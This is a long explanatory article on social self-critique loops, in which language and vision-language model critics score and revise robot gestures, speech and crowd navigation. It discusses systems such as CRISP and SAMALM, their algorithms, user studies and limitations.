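# Robots That Critique and Revise Their Own Social Behavior

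## What a social self-critique loop is

In a social self-critique loop, a robot, or a simulated agent with a body, proposes a behavior towards people, a model judges it, and the robot revises it before or after acting. The proposing part is called the actor, and the judging part is called the critic. In recent systems, both are usually large language models or vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video and text as input and answer in text. The critic judges behavior against social norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave in a situation, such as waiting one's turn. Most of these loops have so far run in simulation or on recordings, and few have run in live encounters.

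*Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that had to acknowledge a passer-by without speaking. A language model did the actor's part of the loop in two steps. It first described what a human would do, which was to make eye contact and smile or nod. It then adapted this for a robot with no face, which would turn its head towards the person and show a pattern on a light strip in place of the smile.

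The rest of the round is invented for illustration. A simulator plays the motion, and a VLM receives a few still frames with a one-line description of the scene. It scores the motion 5 out of 10 and objects that the light comes on before the head has turned, so the person may not realize that the signal is for them. The actor moves the head turn to the start and adds a nod. The new frames get 8 out of 10, the pass mark, and the robot keeps the greeting. No human has looked at it yet, and the person in the corridor may still find the greeting odd even though the VLM found the frames acceptable.

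### The algorithm

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the general form for text, with one model in every role. Adapted to a robot, with x for the situation, A for the actor and C for the critic, it runs as follows:

1. Propose a behavior: b₀ = A(x).
2. Perform or simulate bₜ and keep a record of it, oₜ. The record may be video frames, joint angles or just the text of the plan.
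3. Obtain a score and a written criticism: (sₜ, cₜ) = C(x, oₜ).
4. Stop if sₜ reaches the threshold τ, or if t has reached the maximum number of attempts.
5. Otherwise revise, bₜ₊₁ = A(x, b₀, c₀, …, bₜ, cₜ), and go back to step 2.

The text version has no equivalent of step 2 because a model can read a draft directly, whereas a robot may not move as planned. Step 5 gives the actor every earlier attempt and criticism so that it is less likely to repeat a mistake.

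The written criticism is an important part of the loop. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite passages to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When the task was to make code run faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Revising a greeting is probably more like rewriting a passage than speeding up code. If so, a critic that returned only a number would lose much of the loop's benefit.

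The limit on attempts varies. Madaan and colleagues allowed four rounds, and Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) allowed five in *ReplanVLM*, a system for robot arms. Most of the gain tends to come early. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 required concepts, the average scores for successive drafts were 29.0, 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Later drafts can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. For such tasks, Madaan and colleagues had the model score each aspect separately and chose among the drafts.

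When the attempts run out, Mei and colleagues count the task as failed. A robot in a corridor does not have that option, because the person is still walking towards it, so it needs a simple default such as slowing down and keeping to one side.

### When the revision happens

Developers can run the loop offline in a simulator and store the revised behavior before anyone meets the robot. *The Robot's Inner Critic* (Lim, Yoon and Park, 2026) presents CRISP, a system that uses a vision-language model (VLM) to critique simulated gestures, and reports 10 to 20 minutes of replanning per behavior. That delay is tolerable when no one is waiting for the robot to respond. But the VLM evaluates the robot's response to a described person ("a person waves"), and a real person may do something else.

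A robot has seconds at most to revise its behavior during an encounter. It can check an action beforehand or afterward, and Mei and colleagues do both. One VLM prompt reviews the plan and code before the arm moves, and another compares images of the table from before and after. The later check contributed more in their work with objects. The earlier one should matter more with people, because a robot cannot undo an interruption the way it can put back a block. In *Multi-Agent LLM Actor-Critic Framework for Social Robot Navigation* (Wang, Obi and Min, 2025), critics score each movement through a simulated crowd before the robot makes it.

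Mei and colleagues concluded in 2024 that network delays ruled out real-time use of their system. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial remedy for a trash-collecting robot in a café. The robot called the vision-language model only when a simple detector picked up a shift of gaze or the robot came within 1.2 meters of someone, which cut the number of calls from 487 to 129.

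A robot revises its behavior between encounters by storing lessons in memory. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes a short lesson after a failed trial, and the actor reads it at the start of the next trial. The model's weights do not change. For the corridor robot, a lesson might be that people carrying boxes do not look up, so it should make room instead of nodding.

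The memory usually holds one to three lessons. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household version that keeps three and discards the oldest first. Three would be too few for a robot working even one morning in a busy building. Longer memories also have a drawback, because a wrong lesson remains after the encounter that produced it. The systematic review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats shared history as a foundation of long-term personalization and lists drift among the risks of generative interaction.

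### Who does the judging

The simplest critic is the actor's own model under a different prompt. Park, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly*, had small VLMs criticize, revise and verify their own step-by-step plans, and the results beat those of models a hundred times larger. But a model may well overlook the same errors when judging its work as when writing it. Madaan and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the loop produced almost no improvement. The gain rose above five points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

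A different model can supply that outside view, but separate roles can share one model. Mei and colleagues ran their planner and both checkers on GPT-4V, and Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o as both actor and critic. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used separate models. A language model planned for a kitchen robot, and an image classifier trained for the purpose checked whether each step had worked.

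Developers can also train a critic on human preferences. For *HALO* (2025), a robot navigation system, people answered five yes-or-no questions about the robot's camera view, such as whether the robot could turn left or was in danger. *HALO* used their answers to train a model that scores possible movements. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) predicts how appropriate one particular person would find an action. It uses the same method that shopping and film sites use to predict a customer's rating from the ratings of similar customers. One of its two datasets holds 9,238 annotations of household scenes from 444 people. These critics are based on real human judgments, but they return a number without a reason, so something else has to work out what to change.

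The critic can also be a person. In the system built by Mahadevan and colleagues, a user could type feedback, such as that the robot should nod when it first sees someone, and a language model determined whether to change the plan or only the code. One user gave feedback on ten behaviors, for up to ten rounds each, and thirty other people then rated videos of the results. The corrections significantly changed the ratings of only one of the ten behaviors. Mahadevan and colleagues note that the corrected versions suit the person who corrected them and may not suit others.

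### How this differs from the critic in reinforcement learning

The words "actor" and "critic" come from reinforcement learning, where they have a narrower meaning. There the critic is a learned estimate of future reward. For a state s it predicts V(s), the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the rewards still to come and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step the algorithm compares the prediction with what happened:

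δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. A positive δ means things went better than predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action, and the critic raises its estimate.

A language-model critic evaluates the behavior it is shown and gives reasons, without making such a forecast. The revision normally changes a plan or a prompt, not the weights of either model. Shinn and colleagues consider the reasons an advantage because, unlike a single number, they can identify the action that went wrong. They also concede that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

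I think the more important difference between a reinforcement-learning critic and a VLM critic is whether later experience corrects their mistakes. If a reinforcement-learning critic overrates a greeting, later rewards lower its estimate, provided that the reward function accounts for the person's annoyance. A VLM with fixed weights will probably keep overrating the same greeting. Wang and colleagues write that their critics remove the need for a conventional reward function, but the designers have moved their reward function into the prompts, which list point penalties for coming too close to people.

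### Where the idea came from

Robots could replan from feedback in words before the loop took its present form. Huang and colleagues gave their planner short reports on whether the last step had succeeded and which objects were in view. A person supplied the list of objects. Over 120 kitchen trials, some of which the researchers deliberately disrupted, the success rate was 60.4%, compared with 30.8% for a planner without feedback.

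The text versions followed in March 2023. Madaan and colleagues tested theirs on seven tasks. The largest gain was in writing conversational replies, the task closest to social behavior, where the preference score for GPT-4's replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Shinn and colleagues added memory across trials, and their agent completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks. Their evaluator was a hand-written rule that flagged a trial if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps, and a rule that simple probably couldn't detect rudeness.

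In January 2024, Mahadevan and colleagues applied the loop to expressive behavior, with GPT-4 generating the behavior and a person critiquing it. Viewers rated the corrected behaviors higher than a professional animator's in two of ten cases and lower in two. That July, Mei and colleagues reported 94.2% success on seven object-handling tasks, each run ten times, compared with 68.6% without their two checks. Lim and colleagues later combined these lines of work by replacing the human corrector with a VLM. Newer models have since surpassed all those used in these studies, so the figures are better evidence about the loop's design than about what it can achieve now.

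### Why a greeting is harder to check than a grasp

When a robot reaches for a cup, it either grasps the cup or doesn't. Camera-based detectors sometimes misjudge the result. Huang and colleagues note that a false alarm causes a needless retry, while a missed failure leaves the planner with incorrect information about the room. Still, whether the robot is holding the cup is a matter of fact, and a second look can settle it.

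No sensor detects whether a greeting was polite, and completing a task doesn't show that the robot behaved well. A robot can deliver a parcel even if it forces its way past people who are talking. *NormAct* (2026) illustrates this with a benchmark of 550 everyday scenarios in which an agent can reach its goal either by following an unstated norm or by breaking it.

People also disagree about what the right behavior is. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people written scenes with a companion robot, from a set of 210, and asked which of the possible actions they would prefer. On average, the most popular action drew 51.5% of the choices. In one scene, 12 of 17 respondents marked quiet companionship as appropriate, but only one of those 12 put it first, so a critic's verdict could depend on whether its prompt asks for an acceptable action or the best one. When one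 scene appeared twice, 43 participants gave the same top choice both times and 56 changed it, though some of the changes may have been due to inattention.

Seven language models from 2026 answered the same scenes under 16 assigned personalities and still varied less than the people did, making between 2.06 and 3.46 distinct choices per scene, compared with 4.68 for the people. A critic built on such a model may therefore judge behavior by a narrower range of preferences than the people around the robot have.

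The person may also give no verdict. In the café study by Bu and colleagues, a hidden operator steered the robot towards people 106 times. Someone put trash in it 42 times, and the other 64 times it withdrew because nobody showed interest. Little of this involved speech. People looked away or carried on with what they were doing, and carrying on could mean either that they had not noticed the robot or that they were deliberately ignoring it.

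## Revising gestures and expressive movement

CRISP (Critique-and-Replan for Interactive Social Presence), which Lim and colleagues published in March 2026, is probably the most complete loop so far for revising body language without a human corrector. It takes a file describing a robot's body and a sentence describing what a person is doing, and produces a gesture in reply. It builds on GenEM, the system Mahadevan and colleagues used for the corridor greeting. GenEM combines skills programmers have already written for the robot, such as panning the head or showing a light pattern. CRISP sets the angle of each joint itself, so it can make movements nobody has programmed, on robots with no library of skills. But most combinations of joint angles mean nothing to a person watching, so CRISP depends more on its critic.

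### Writing the first version

A language model reads the robot's structure file, which lists the parts of the body and how they connect. It extracts each movable joint with its minimum and maximum angles, and writes a short summary of the body. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid, the summary lists seven degrees of freedom in each arm and a waist that can bend and turn.

Language models have trouble predicting from numbers alone where an arm will end up, so CRISP makes a picture dictionary. The simulator poses each joint at its default angle and at a quarter of its full range to either side, and saves a full-body view and a close-up of each pose.

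The next module plans the response, using GenEM's method of translating what a human would do into what the robot can do. Given "A person waves their hand to greet you," a robot that cannot smile turns its torso towards the person, raises an arm and waves from the wrist. CRISP adds timing by splitting the behavior into steps and estimating how long each one takes. For example, the waist might turn slightly left during the first second.

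A VLM then converts each step into joint commands. To tilt the head upward, it compares pictures of the two neck joints and picks the one that moves the head up and down rather than the one that turns it sideways. The pictures also show how far a given value moves the joint, so if a moderate tilt is shown at 0.5 radians and the step requires a larger one, the VLM writes a larger number. Producing the first version takes about three minutes, and this module accounts for half of that.

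### Finding the faulty step

The simulator performs the gesture, and CRISP saves still images of it, called keyframes. If a joint moves to a single pose, CRISP saves one frame at the end. If the movement goes back and forth, as a wave does, CRISP saves a frame each time the joint's angular velocity reaches zero, which happens at both ends of every swing.

The critic is a VLM that receives these frames and the description of the situation. It judges whether the motion is socially appropriate, human-like and complete. If it finds nothing wrong, the process ends. Otherwise it writes a criticism, for example that a natural greeting needs some wrist movement.

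The critic then picks the step of the plan that best matches this criticism. When several steps match, it picks the earliest, because a change there affects everything that follows. For instance, if the arm is too low, adjusting the wrist will not make the wave look right. The VLM then proposes changing, deleting or adding a joint command in that step. Lim and colleagues show this with a robot that guides a person to an empty seat on its right. Two rounds of revision changed only the second and fifth steps of its plan.

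### Searching for a better joint angle

A critic can tell that a wrist should bend further more easily than it can name the right angle, so CRISP finds the angle by trial and error. It tries three candidates per round, and the VLM scores each from 1 to 10. In the first round, two candidates follow the criticism and one goes the opposite way, in case the criticism points the search in a bad direction. After that, let v* be the best candidate of the latest round, R* its score and σ the width of the search:

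- If R* is 8 or more, keep v* and stop.
- If R* is at least 5 but below 8, narrow the search: σ = α · σ_base, with α below 1.
- If R* is below 5, widen it: σ = β · σ_base, with β above 1.
- Draw three new candidates from a normal distribution with mean v* and standard deviation σ, and move any that exceed the joint's limits back to the limit.
- If the best scores stay at 2 or less, return to the critic and try another joint.

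For the G1, Lim and colleagues set σ_base to 0.6 radians, α to 0.4 and β to 1.5. This makes the width 0.24 radians (about 14 degrees) after a best score of 6, and 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees) after a best score of 4. They chose these settings by experiment for each robot, so a developer would still need to do some tuning for a new robot.

Suppose the G1 waves with a nearly stiff wrist, which bends only 0.2 radians at the end of each swing, although the joint can move from −1.6 to 1.6 radians. The angles and scores in this table are invented for illustration, but the widths follow from the settings above.

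| Round | Center and width of search | Candidates (radians) | Scores | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set by the criticism | 0.35, 0.50, −0.20 | 3, 4, 1 | Best is 4, so widen to 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.50, width 0.9 | 1.25, −0.30, 1.60 (cut from 1.85) | 6, 1, 5 | Best is 6, so narrow to 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.25, width 0.24 | 1.02, 1.31, 1.44 | 8, 6, 5 | Stop and keep 1.02 |

The revised wave then goes back to the critic, which looks at the whole gesture again and may find fault with another step.

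The score mostly measures whether the joint did what the criticism asked, although the project page calls it a reward for social appropriateness. A score of 8 to 10 means that the movement succeeded, 5 to 7 that it went the right way but not far enough, 3 or 4 that it was wrong but not backwards, and 1 or 2 that it went the opposite way. The social judgment comes earlier, in the written verdict on the whole gesture, so if that verdict is mistaken, the search will favor movements that follow the mistake.

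The rule also doesn't keep the best result so far. If a score of 6 leads to a narrow search and all three new candidates score lower, the published formula still moves the center to the best of the three. CRISP logs the earlier values, so keeping the best one would be easy, although picking the highest of several scores tends to favor candidates that the critic happens to overrate.

### The user study

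Lim and colleagues tested CRISP on five simulated robots: two mobile manipulators (the Everyday Robot and the Stretch 3), the two-armed TIAGo, the small duck-shaped Open Mini Duck, and the humanoid G1. Each robot had four scenarios of its own, for a total of 20. One was simple and well defined, such as a greeting, one called for a response to an emotion, and one was a direct command. The fourth was complicated, such as a person who waits excitedly for a result online and then slumps into a chair on seeing it.

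Fifty people from English-speaking countries, with a mean age of 42, watched video clips of the simulations. Each person rated three of the five robots. Three systems performed every scenario: the full CRISP, CRISP without its critic and replanning, and a modified GenEM. For each clip, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy the behavior was to understand, how well it suited the situation and how likeable it was.

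The mean rating was 4.5 for the full system, 3.79 without replanning and 3.4 for the modified GenEM. All the differences between pairs of systems were statistically significant, and the systems ranked in the same order on each question. Participants gave such similar answers to the three questions that Lim and colleagues combined them into one score. The study therefore can't show whether replanning made the gestures more polite or just easier to read.

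In the comparison with CRISP, GenEM had no ready-made skills to combine and had to write joint angles directly from a list of joints and their limits. This put the systems on equal terms, but GenEM was not designed to work this way. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on a robot with a good library of skills.

The comparison between the two versions of CRISP is cleaner. Replanning added a substantial 0.71 points, just over 0.6 standard deviations. But it also gave the system many more attempts. A version that produced several gestures and picked one without criticism would have shown how much of the gain came from the critic's advice. The mean of 4.5 is only half a point above the middle of the scale, so the average viewer found the revised gestures no more than acceptable.

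Tests of GenEM suggest that finding corrections that improve a robot's behavior is harder than getting the system to follow them. In one experiment, Mahadevan and colleagues asked the system, which uses GPT-4, to insert an action, swap the order of two actions, repeat an action or do without one of the robot's capabilities. It succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts. Yet the single user's corrections had barely changed viewers' ratings. In a second study, with 24 participants, an experimenter corrected ten behaviors until they resembled a professional animator's versions. Ratings improved for two of the ten and fell for none.

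When Mahadevan and colleagues ran the same prompts on a simulated four-legged robot, all five attempts at approaching a person broke a social norm. In some, the robot headed for the exact spot where the person stood instead of a point a safe distance away. A critic with a picture of the scene could probably have caught that mistake.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Lim and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of CRISP one at a time. They used a single task, the G1 returning a wave, and ran each version five times with a limit of ten replans. Ten evaluators watched the videos and marked each as a success, a failure or unsure, and "unsure" counted as a failure.

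| Version | Successes (out of 5) | Images sent to the VLM | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.6 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| One candidate per round | 1.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Whole plan revised at once | 0.9 | 140.0 | 10.0 |
| Several camera views | 3.7 | 41.2 | 3.4 |
| No close-ups | 2.6 | 13.8 | 4.4 |

Revising the whole plan at once did worst, using up all ten replans in every run and needing almost 14 times as many images as the full system. This is probably because each rewrite disturbs steps that were already good, so the critic keeps finding new faults, whereas repairing the earliest faulty step leaves the rest of the gesture unchanged.

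Trying only one candidate per round was nearly as bad. Lim and colleagues think this version got stuck near a poor value. The close-ups also mattered, probably because a bend of the wrist during a wave takes up very little of a full-body picture. Extra camera views quadrupled the number of images but lowered the success count, perhaps because they buried the detail the critic needed.

Lim and colleagues describe the success count inconsistently. They report 4.6 as a number out of five runs, but their formula adds up the successes marked by all ten evaluators and divides by five, which would make it a score out of ten. The full system's success rate is 92% on the first reading and 46% on the second. The ranking of the versions is the same either way, but it comes from one gesture on one robot. That gesture, a wave, suits this method unusually well because a single joint makes most of the difference.

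### What the critic misses

Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o, accessed in August 2025, as both actor and critic, so the loop can correct only the social errors that GPT-4o can detect. A developer could replace the critic without changing the rest of the system, but Lim and colleagues did not test another model in that role.

The critic also didn't have to interpret the person's behavior, because a written sentence supplied the context, such as that someone was sad or was commanding the robot to swing its arms. A working robot would have to infer this from its camera and microphone, and might get it wrong before the loop began. *Context-Aware Generation and Modulation of Expressive Motion Behavior using Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that takes some of this information directly from sound and images. Its tests include a knocking sound, and a picture of a happy person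 together with a spoken greeting. The researchers ran it on Pepper (a humanoid on wheels), a four-legged robot and an industrial arm.

Still images don't show speed or smoothness, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. Their method of choosing frames makes this worse for waves and similar movements, because it captures the joint only when it has stopped. A fast wave and a very slow one with the same swing produce the same frames, as do a smooth wave and a jerky one. Yet people readily notice these differences, and a slow wave can look reluctant.

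*TEXEDO* (2026), a system that generates humanoid motion from text, scores its results from evenly spaced frames, which would at least catch the arm in mid-swing. It sends GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash either 8 or 16 frames with one of two sets of instructions, then averages the scores from all eight combinations. It instructs the models to look for failures and not to assume a match when the evidence is unclear. Using two models should reduce the influence of either one's peculiarities. But the scores measure whether the motion fits its description, which is easier to judge than whether it was a good response to a person.

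Another approach is to calculate the missing information from the movement itself. *PAMoR* (2026) uses the positions and speeds of a humanoid's joints to compute the valence and arousal of its motion (how pleasant and how energetic it appears). It then uses these numbers to generate emotional movement on the G1 in real time. The system does not yet check whether the robot's actual motion still conveys the intended emotion, which the paper lists as the first question for future work. The same numbers could give a critic like CRISP's some information about tempo, although the formula weights its cues equally by convention and still needs calibration.

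CRISP's replanning takes 10 to 20 minutes, in rounds of about two and a half minutes each. Lim and colleagues suggest using its output to train faster models that could respond live. CRISP also covers only the upper body, so a gesture that involves walking would need another controller to keep the robot balanced.

### Sad and frightened people

The modified GenEM did better than the full CRISP in two scenarios, both from the group about emotions. In one, a person with a sad expression stood in front of the Open Mini Duck, and viewers rated CRISP 3.9 and GenEM 4.4. In the other, a person cowered in fear in front of TIAGo. CRISP did well on all the robots when the person gave a clear command.

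Lim and colleagues attribute this to differences in what people expect. When someone is sad, some viewers may want the robot to comfort the person, while others may prefer it to do something funny. No single gesture will satisfy both groups, however much a VLM refines it.

That explains why ratings would be mediocre for every system, but it doesn't quite explain why GenEM's were higher. The critic may be making the gestures too emphatic. Its instructions favor complete, human-like gestures, so it may reject small or hesitant movements and keep revising, even though a frightened person might prefer a robot that barely moves. With only two scenarios, the result could also be due to chance.

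### Human judges and the narrowing of gestures

Before CRISP, researchers usually relied on human corrections to revise gestures. In *EMOTION* (2024), a researcher reviewed ten humanoid gestures in simulation, such as a thumbs-up and a fist pump, and gave up to five rounds of feedback on each. The results therefore reflect one expert's idea of a good gesture.

*Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) used judgments from many more people. GPT-4.1 wrote joint commands for Pepper to accompany 50 spoken phrases, including greetings, apologies and explanations. In each of five rounds, 50 new participants rated videos of the real robot for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity on a five-point scale. Between rounds, the researchers trained the model to prefer the higher-rated gestures and added a summary of the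 ratings and comments to its prompt.

Ratings were significantly higher in the fifth round than in the first on all three measures. For example, the relevance of gestures accompanying encouragement rose from 2.00 to 2.78. Expressiveness improved less, by 0.32 points at most. Much of the gain came in the second round, after which scores fell somewhat and then recovered. Even at the end, only about half the ratings were above 3.

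The model also overcorrected in response to criticism. After participants complained about arm movements, it almost stopped using the arms. In the next round it replaced many gestures with nods. By the fifth round it was repeating sequences from earlier rounds. When the researchers removed the feedback history from the prompt, it used the same four or five gestures for everything. Participants may have encouraged this, since they were more forgiving of a robot that moved too little than of one that made jerky or exaggerated movements.

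This matters for CRISP because the narrowing occurred even with human raters instead of a VLM, so at least part of the problem comes from repeatedly rewarding whatever scored well before. CRISP revises each gesture separately and does not retrain its model, which should partly protect it. But Lim and colleagues also propose using its output as training data, and a model trained on thousands of gestures approved by one critic could end up with a similarly small repertoire. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a VLM's self-critique to their system in future work.

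### A critic that has to guess the message

CRISP tells its critic what the robot is responding to before showing it the gesture. *See2Refine* (Xia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) gives its critic a harder and more realistic task. A language model designs signals that a driverless car or delivery robot could send to people nearby, using mechanical eyes, a light bar or a mechanical arm. The critic, the VLM GPT-5-mini, reviews a video of each signal rendered from the intended recipient's position.

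At first, the VLM does not know the message. It has to guess what the vehicle means, state how certain it is, and rate whether the signal seems meant for the viewer and how far it would trust the vehicle. Only then does it learn the intended message and rate whether people would accept the signal and whether the signal fits the message. The overall score is

K = (κ × s) + t + τ + u + c

Here κ is the VLM's certainty, s is the similarity between its guess and the real message, t is targeting, τ is trust, u is acceptance and c is consistency. Because certainty is multiplied by similarity, a signal scores low if the VLM is confident about the wrong message. A gesture critic could use the same test. If a VLM that is not given the plan mistakes a comforting gesture for a shrug, a person may well make the same mistake.

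CRISP revises one gesture at a time, while Xia and colleagues used the scores to train the designer model, a small Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters. The three rounds of training took at least 60 hours. Afterwards, the model could produce a signal in about seven seconds without rendering or criticism.

Eighteen people then rated videos of the eyes and the light bar. The trained model's average ratings were 7.7% higher than the base model's for the eyes and 7.9% higher for the light bar. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 did better than the trained model without this training, so using a stronger model helped more than the loop did. It would be useful to know whether criticism also helps these stronger models, because robots in 2026 could use them.

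The critic's scores rose more than people's did. Between the end of the initial training and the third round, its acceptance score rose by 10% for the eyes and 21% for the light bar, compared with 5.0% and 12.5% in the human study. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Trust scores hardly moved during training. Xia and colleagues suspect that trust is harder for a VLM to judge than whether a signal matches its message, and that their plain backgrounds left out details people rely on. They also note earlier evidence that people and VLMs agree on which of two signals is better only when the difference in scores is large. This is a particular concern for CRISP's narrow search, which compares gestures that differ by a few degrees.

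### Revising speech during a conversation

Speech is easier to revise in time than movement, because a critic can read a sentence before the robot says it. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024), in *More than Chit-Chat*, built a critique-and-revise loop to help Jibo, a small tabletop robot, make small talk, which language models do badly. In their tests, three models were prompted to chat casually but gave long, detailed and overly helpful answers, which got longer as the conversation went on.

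One copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo spoke and another acted as the observer. The observer relied on separate programs, rather than its own impression, to measure each reply's length, emotional tone, level of detail, coherence and resemblance to an offer of help. If a reply was slightly off, the robot said it anyway and the speaking model received advice for its next turn. If it was far off, the observer could make the speaking model rewrite it up to three times.

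Of 250 replies in a text-only trial, 106 led to advice for the next reply and only 14 to a rewrite. The critique loop kept up with the conversation because most corrections applied to the next reply and added no delay, though this meant letting mediocre replies through. A robot could treat gestures the same way, by finishing a slightly stiff wave and loosening the next one.

Twenty-five people then talked to Jibo in person with and without the observer. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with the plain model's replies, while 23 described the observer's version with words such as "natural" or "relevant." Another 100 people compared videos of five of the participants and rated the observer's version between 1.0 and 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales. These ratings are more convincing than those from the text-only trial, which scored the replies on the same qualities the observer enforced. They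 also come from live conversations with a real robot, and CRISP has not yet been tested in such conversations.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati later turned the observer into a general method in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), and they have also used it for autism therapy at home and for calming conflicts in schools. Each rule has a threshold and a tolerance. If a reply needs an empathy score of 0.50 and the tolerance is 0.05, a score of 0.47 passes, perhaps with some advice, but 0.21 fails. With a tolerance of 0.01, both fail. If rewriting does not help, the system uses a safe reply prepared in advance. CRISP applies the same pass mark to every gesture, whereas this method lets a developer be stricter about frightening someone than about a clumsy nod. Ramnauth and colleagues say it offers no absolute guarantee, since the scores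 may be wrong.

A similar process can steer movement while it is happening, at least for animated characters. In *Social Agent* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model directs two characters who are talking to each other. At the start of each short segment, it receives their positions, head directions and a description of their latest poses. It then selects behaviors for them, such as making eye contact or copying each other's gestures, and another model generates the motion. The system gives no score and never redoes a segment, but if one character has been staring past the other, the next segment can bring its gaze back. This avoids the long wait for replanning, but an awkward movement has already happened by the time the system responds to it.

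### Facial expressions and ready-made gestures

Recent work on robot faces has concentrated on producing a suitable expression the first time. *Xpress* (2025) uses language models in three phases to choose expressions based on the conversation, its emotional context and the expressions already generated. *Emo-H2A* (2026) has no separate step for choosing expressions. As a language model produces each word fragment, the system reads valence and arousal from the model's internal state and moves the face to match. The expression can change mid-sentence, which leaves no time for a critic to review it first, but a critic could review a recording afterwards and adjust how strongly the face responds.

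Another way to reduce the need for criticism is to limit what the actor can do. In *EmoPose* (2026), a VLM chooses and orders gestures from a library of 29 upper-body movements, and conventional software controls the joints. All 160 simulated trials ran to completion, but the full planner scored 76.5% on the project's own benchmark, so the robot can perform a gesture correctly and still have chosen the wrong one. A critic for this kind of robot could check the choice in text before the robot moved, without images of its wrists, and about as quickly as Jibo's observer checks a sentence. However, the robot could not invent gestures outside the library.

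## Revising how robots move among people

A critic can measure more about a robot's movement through a crowd than about a gesture. The robot can record how close it came to each person, how fast it was going and whether it blocked someone's path, and researchers have standard scores for much of this. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) compares eleven such scores with people's survey answers. The scores include the robot's average speed, its total turning, how near it came to the closest person, and the share of time it spent in each of four zones around people (intimate, personal, social and public).

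No instrument measures comfort, so researchers tend to infer it from distance. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of planners trained by reinforcement learning, lists separation distance among the most common social measures. Even the measures labeled "comfort" are mostly based on how often or how closely the robot approaches people. But in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), the robot's speed also affected pedestrians' comfort, and minimum distance was not the most important aspect of its motion. A navigation critic that judges every distance correctly can therefore still misjudge whether people were comfortable. *RESONATE* (2026), which presents a testbed for service robots, describes the choice of measures as an open problem.

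### One critic per robot and one for the group

SAMALM, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2025, applies the self-critique loop to several robots crossing a simulated crowd together. Each time the robots are due to move, it goes through six steps:

1. Software describes the scene to each robot's language model in text. The text gives the robot's position, velocity and goal, the positions and velocities of the people and robots it can see, and where each will be next if it keeps moving in a straight line.
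2. Each robot's own actor writes a velocity for it. The prompt includes that robot's preferred speed and distance from people. A wheeled robot prefers 1.25 meters per second and 0.45 meters, while a drone prefers 1.5 meters per second and 0.85 meters.
3. A local critic scores each robot's proposed velocity.
4. The robots pass their information along a chain to a leader, where a global critic scores the group.
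5. A formula fuses all the scores into one.
6. If the fused score reaches a threshold, the robots move. Otherwise, every actor whose robot scored below the fused score reads the critics' reasons and proposes a new velocity. A reason might be that the robot would come too close to a particular person.

The critics work from checklists. Each score starts at 100 and loses points as follows:

| Critic | Problem | Points lost |
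|---|---|---|
| Local | People inside the robot's preferred distance | 5 per person |
| Local | People within 0.1 meters of contact | 10 per person |
| Local | Too many people close to the robot a few steps ahead | 5 for each person beyond three |
| Global | Robots within 0.1 meters of hitting each other | 10 per robot |
| Global | A run of more than 30 seconds | 1.25 for each second over the average time |
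| Global | More than half the robots about to be crowded by people | 15 per crowded robot |

Nearly all of this is arithmetic on known positions, which ordinary code could do faster and without mistakes. The language model mainly contributes the written reason. The checklists don't cover any norms that depend on what people are doing, such as not cutting between two people who are talking.

### How the scores combine

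The fusion formula is meant to favor the local critics when they agree and the global critic when they don't. For N robots with local scores Q₁ to Q_N and a global score G, the version with standard entropy is:

pᵢ = Qᵢ / (Q₁ + … + Q_N)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_N ln p_N)

ω = H / ln N

Z = ω × (average of the local scores) + (1 − ω) × G

Here pᵢ is one robot's share of the total local score, and H is the entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. The weight ω is 1 when all the local scores are the same and falls as they become less equal. Z is the fused score.

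Suppose three robots are crossing a hall. The first will pass inside its preferred distance from two people and scores 90. The second will do the same with three people and scores 85. The third will almost touch four people, so it loses 20 points for passing inside the preferred distance and 40 for near contact, and scores 40. The global critic takes off 10 points for a near-collision between robots and 30 because the run is 24 seconds over the average, for a score of 60.

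The shares are 0.419, 0.395 and 0.186, so H is 1.044. Dividing H by ln 3 (1.099) gives a weight of 0.95. The local average is 71.7, so the fused score is 0.95 × 71.7 + 0.05 × 60, or about 71.

The developer chooses the threshold. If it were 70, the two good scores would hide the bad one, so the group would pass and the third robot would drive on into four people. Requiring each robot to reach a minimum score would prevent this.

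The entropy weight also responds very little to disagreement. Local scores of 90, 85 and 40 differ widely, yet the global critic determines only 5% of the fused score. When the local scores are equal, it has no influence. Three robots with nobody near them would each score 100 and pass even if they were about to hit one another, because only the global critic checks for collisions between robots.

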